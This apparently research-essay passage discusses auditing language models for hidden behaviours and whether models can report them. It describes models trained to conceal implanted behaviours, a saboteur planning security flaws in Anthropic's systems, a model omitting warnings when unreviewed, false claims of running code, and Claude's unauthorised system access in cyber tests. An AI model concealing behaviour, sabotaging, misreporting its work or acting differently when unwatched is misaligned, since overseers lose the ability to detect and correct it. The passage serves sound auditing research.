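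In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues studied a model that had developed its misbehaviour during training on tasks with exploitable scoring. The model appeared well behaved in evaluations without an obvious grader, so an audit that used only such evaluations would have missed the problem, even if the investigator had read the answers well.

The organisers of an audit with implanted behaviours know what there is to find, so they can tell when auditors have missed something. Nobody has such a list for a model in actual use. In 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and found three. The search had missed a set of records, and staff found a fourth case while assembling material for outside evaluators.

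### Whether the models know what they are hiding

A model's account of its behaviour can leave out an influence because the model is concealing it, because the model has no usable information about it, or because nobody asked. Most of AuditBench's models seem to be concealing it. Before they were trained not to confess, all the document-trained models frequently described their implanted behaviour when questioned. That training made them do so less often, but there is no reason to think it erased the information.

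Even the early confessions are limited evidence of self-knowledge. A document-trained model has learned in training that PRISM-4 flatters its users and that it is PRISM-4. It can combine these facts to report the flattery without drawing on any information about its own answers, much as a person might repeat a doctor's description of their sleepwalking.

The demonstration-trained models are more interesting because their training showed the behaviour without describing it. Most did not confess reliably even before they were trained not to confess, although prefilling made some confess. They may have lacked information about the behaviour, or had it and needed a better prompt.

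Two other results suggest that models can state some of what they learn from demonstrations. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs had learned only from examples of its work. When the researchers prompted it with "The next time I'm deployed," outside its usual role as an assistant, it continued with a plan to insert security flaws into Anthropic's systems. Shenoy and colleagues found that adding a vector to a smaller model's activations more than doubled how often it correctly described its own behaviour. The vector was the same for every behaviour, so the details of each description must have come from the model.

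Shenoy and colleagues conclude that their adapter mostly brings out knowledge the model already has. I think this is likely for many implanted behaviours, but the weights may instead contain the information in a form the model cannot normally put into words, and the adapter may add that ability. The adapter's success would then show that a modified model can report the behaviour, but not that the original model was withholding it.

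This matters for the loan decisions, where the model may have had no usable information about the effect of religion. Honesty steering and prefilling can get a model to disclose information it would otherwise withhold, but they help little if it lacks that information. Success on AuditBench is therefore weak evidence that the same tools would expose the influence of religion. Comparing paired applications avoids this limitation because it does not depend on what the model knows.

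### Using implanted influences to check inclusion and exclusion tests

Inclusion and exclusion tests need a specific factor that changes an answer, but many of AuditBench's behaviours are general habits. The preference for Anthropic's researchers would suit these tests, because an experimenter can add or remove a mention of the user's employer and measure how the answer changes.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces models even better suited to this. One leaves out warnings about obvious dangers, but only when its instructions say that nobody will review its answers. The instructions are otherwise the same, so the researchers know which sentence changes the behaviour. A matching control model was trained on the same instructions but learned to always give the warning.

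In an inclusion condition, a researcher could tell the model to leave out the warning when nobody will review the answer. In an exclusion condition, the researcher would tell it to give the warning regardless. Researchers who know that the influence exists still don't know the true values of control (C) and automatic influence (A), so they could not use a single model to check whether the equations give the right answer. A better test would compare several versions with different amounts of training on the behaviour. More training should increase A and ideally leave C unchanged.

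Suppose C is .5 in two versions, while A is .2 in one and .6 in the other. The inclusion rates would be .6 and .8, and the exclusion rates .1 and .3. Both rates rise by the same amount, so the difference between them is still .5, the value of C. If extra training reduced this difference, either it would have weakened control as well, or the two processes would not be separate in the way the equations assume.

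Training a model not to confess its hidden behaviour would confound this test. An exclusion instruction has to name the influence, and a model that has learned to deny the influence may react to the mention of it. If the behaviour then persisted, a researcher could not tell whether the model was unable to stop it or had learned to deflect any discussion of it. The test should therefore use models without this training. Researchers would also need to check that implanting the behaviour had not damaged the model's general ability to follow instructions. Three of AuditBench's retrained models kept an average of 95.4% of their original performance on tests of this ability.

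It is harder to check whether the tests can detect an influence that a model *cannot report*. This would require two models with the same influence, equally strong in both on paired inputs, but only one model able to report it. Both should learn the influence from examples that never describe it, and neither should learn to hide it. One model could then be trained to report the influence using Zhou and colleagues' method, which trains models to name the information they relied on.

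The other model would have to fail every reasonable direct test, including specific questions, prefilling, honesty steering and an adapter. The same tests would have to succeed on its partner, since otherwise they might be too weak. Running them on a third model without the influence would show how often the tests produce false reports. Even then, researchers could only put an upper limit on how often the model that failed can report the influence. If it gave no correct report in 300 independent attempts, its true rate of correct reports could still be as high as about 1%.

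Kane and colleagues' method for finding hidden behaviours would be useful here because it does not ask the model anything. They retrain a small random share of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form learns to show it more quickly, much as people relearn forgotten material faster than new material. The researchers compare the result with retraining all the adjustable weights:

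R = score after retraining a fraction of the weights / score after retraining all of them

This method distinguished Kane and colleagues' five models from their controls, which ten attempts to provoke the hidden behaviours could not do. It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had implanted, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's occasional false claims to have run code. When the researchers retrained 5% of the adjustable weights, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had found in the model.

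The method needs examples of the suspected behaviour and cannot identify what triggers it, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method is wrong. But it could confirm that the silent model had learned the influence as thoroughly as its partner. Researchers could then give both models the inclusion and exclusion tests. If the estimates of C and A were the same for both, the tests would be measuring control independently of whether a model can report the influence.
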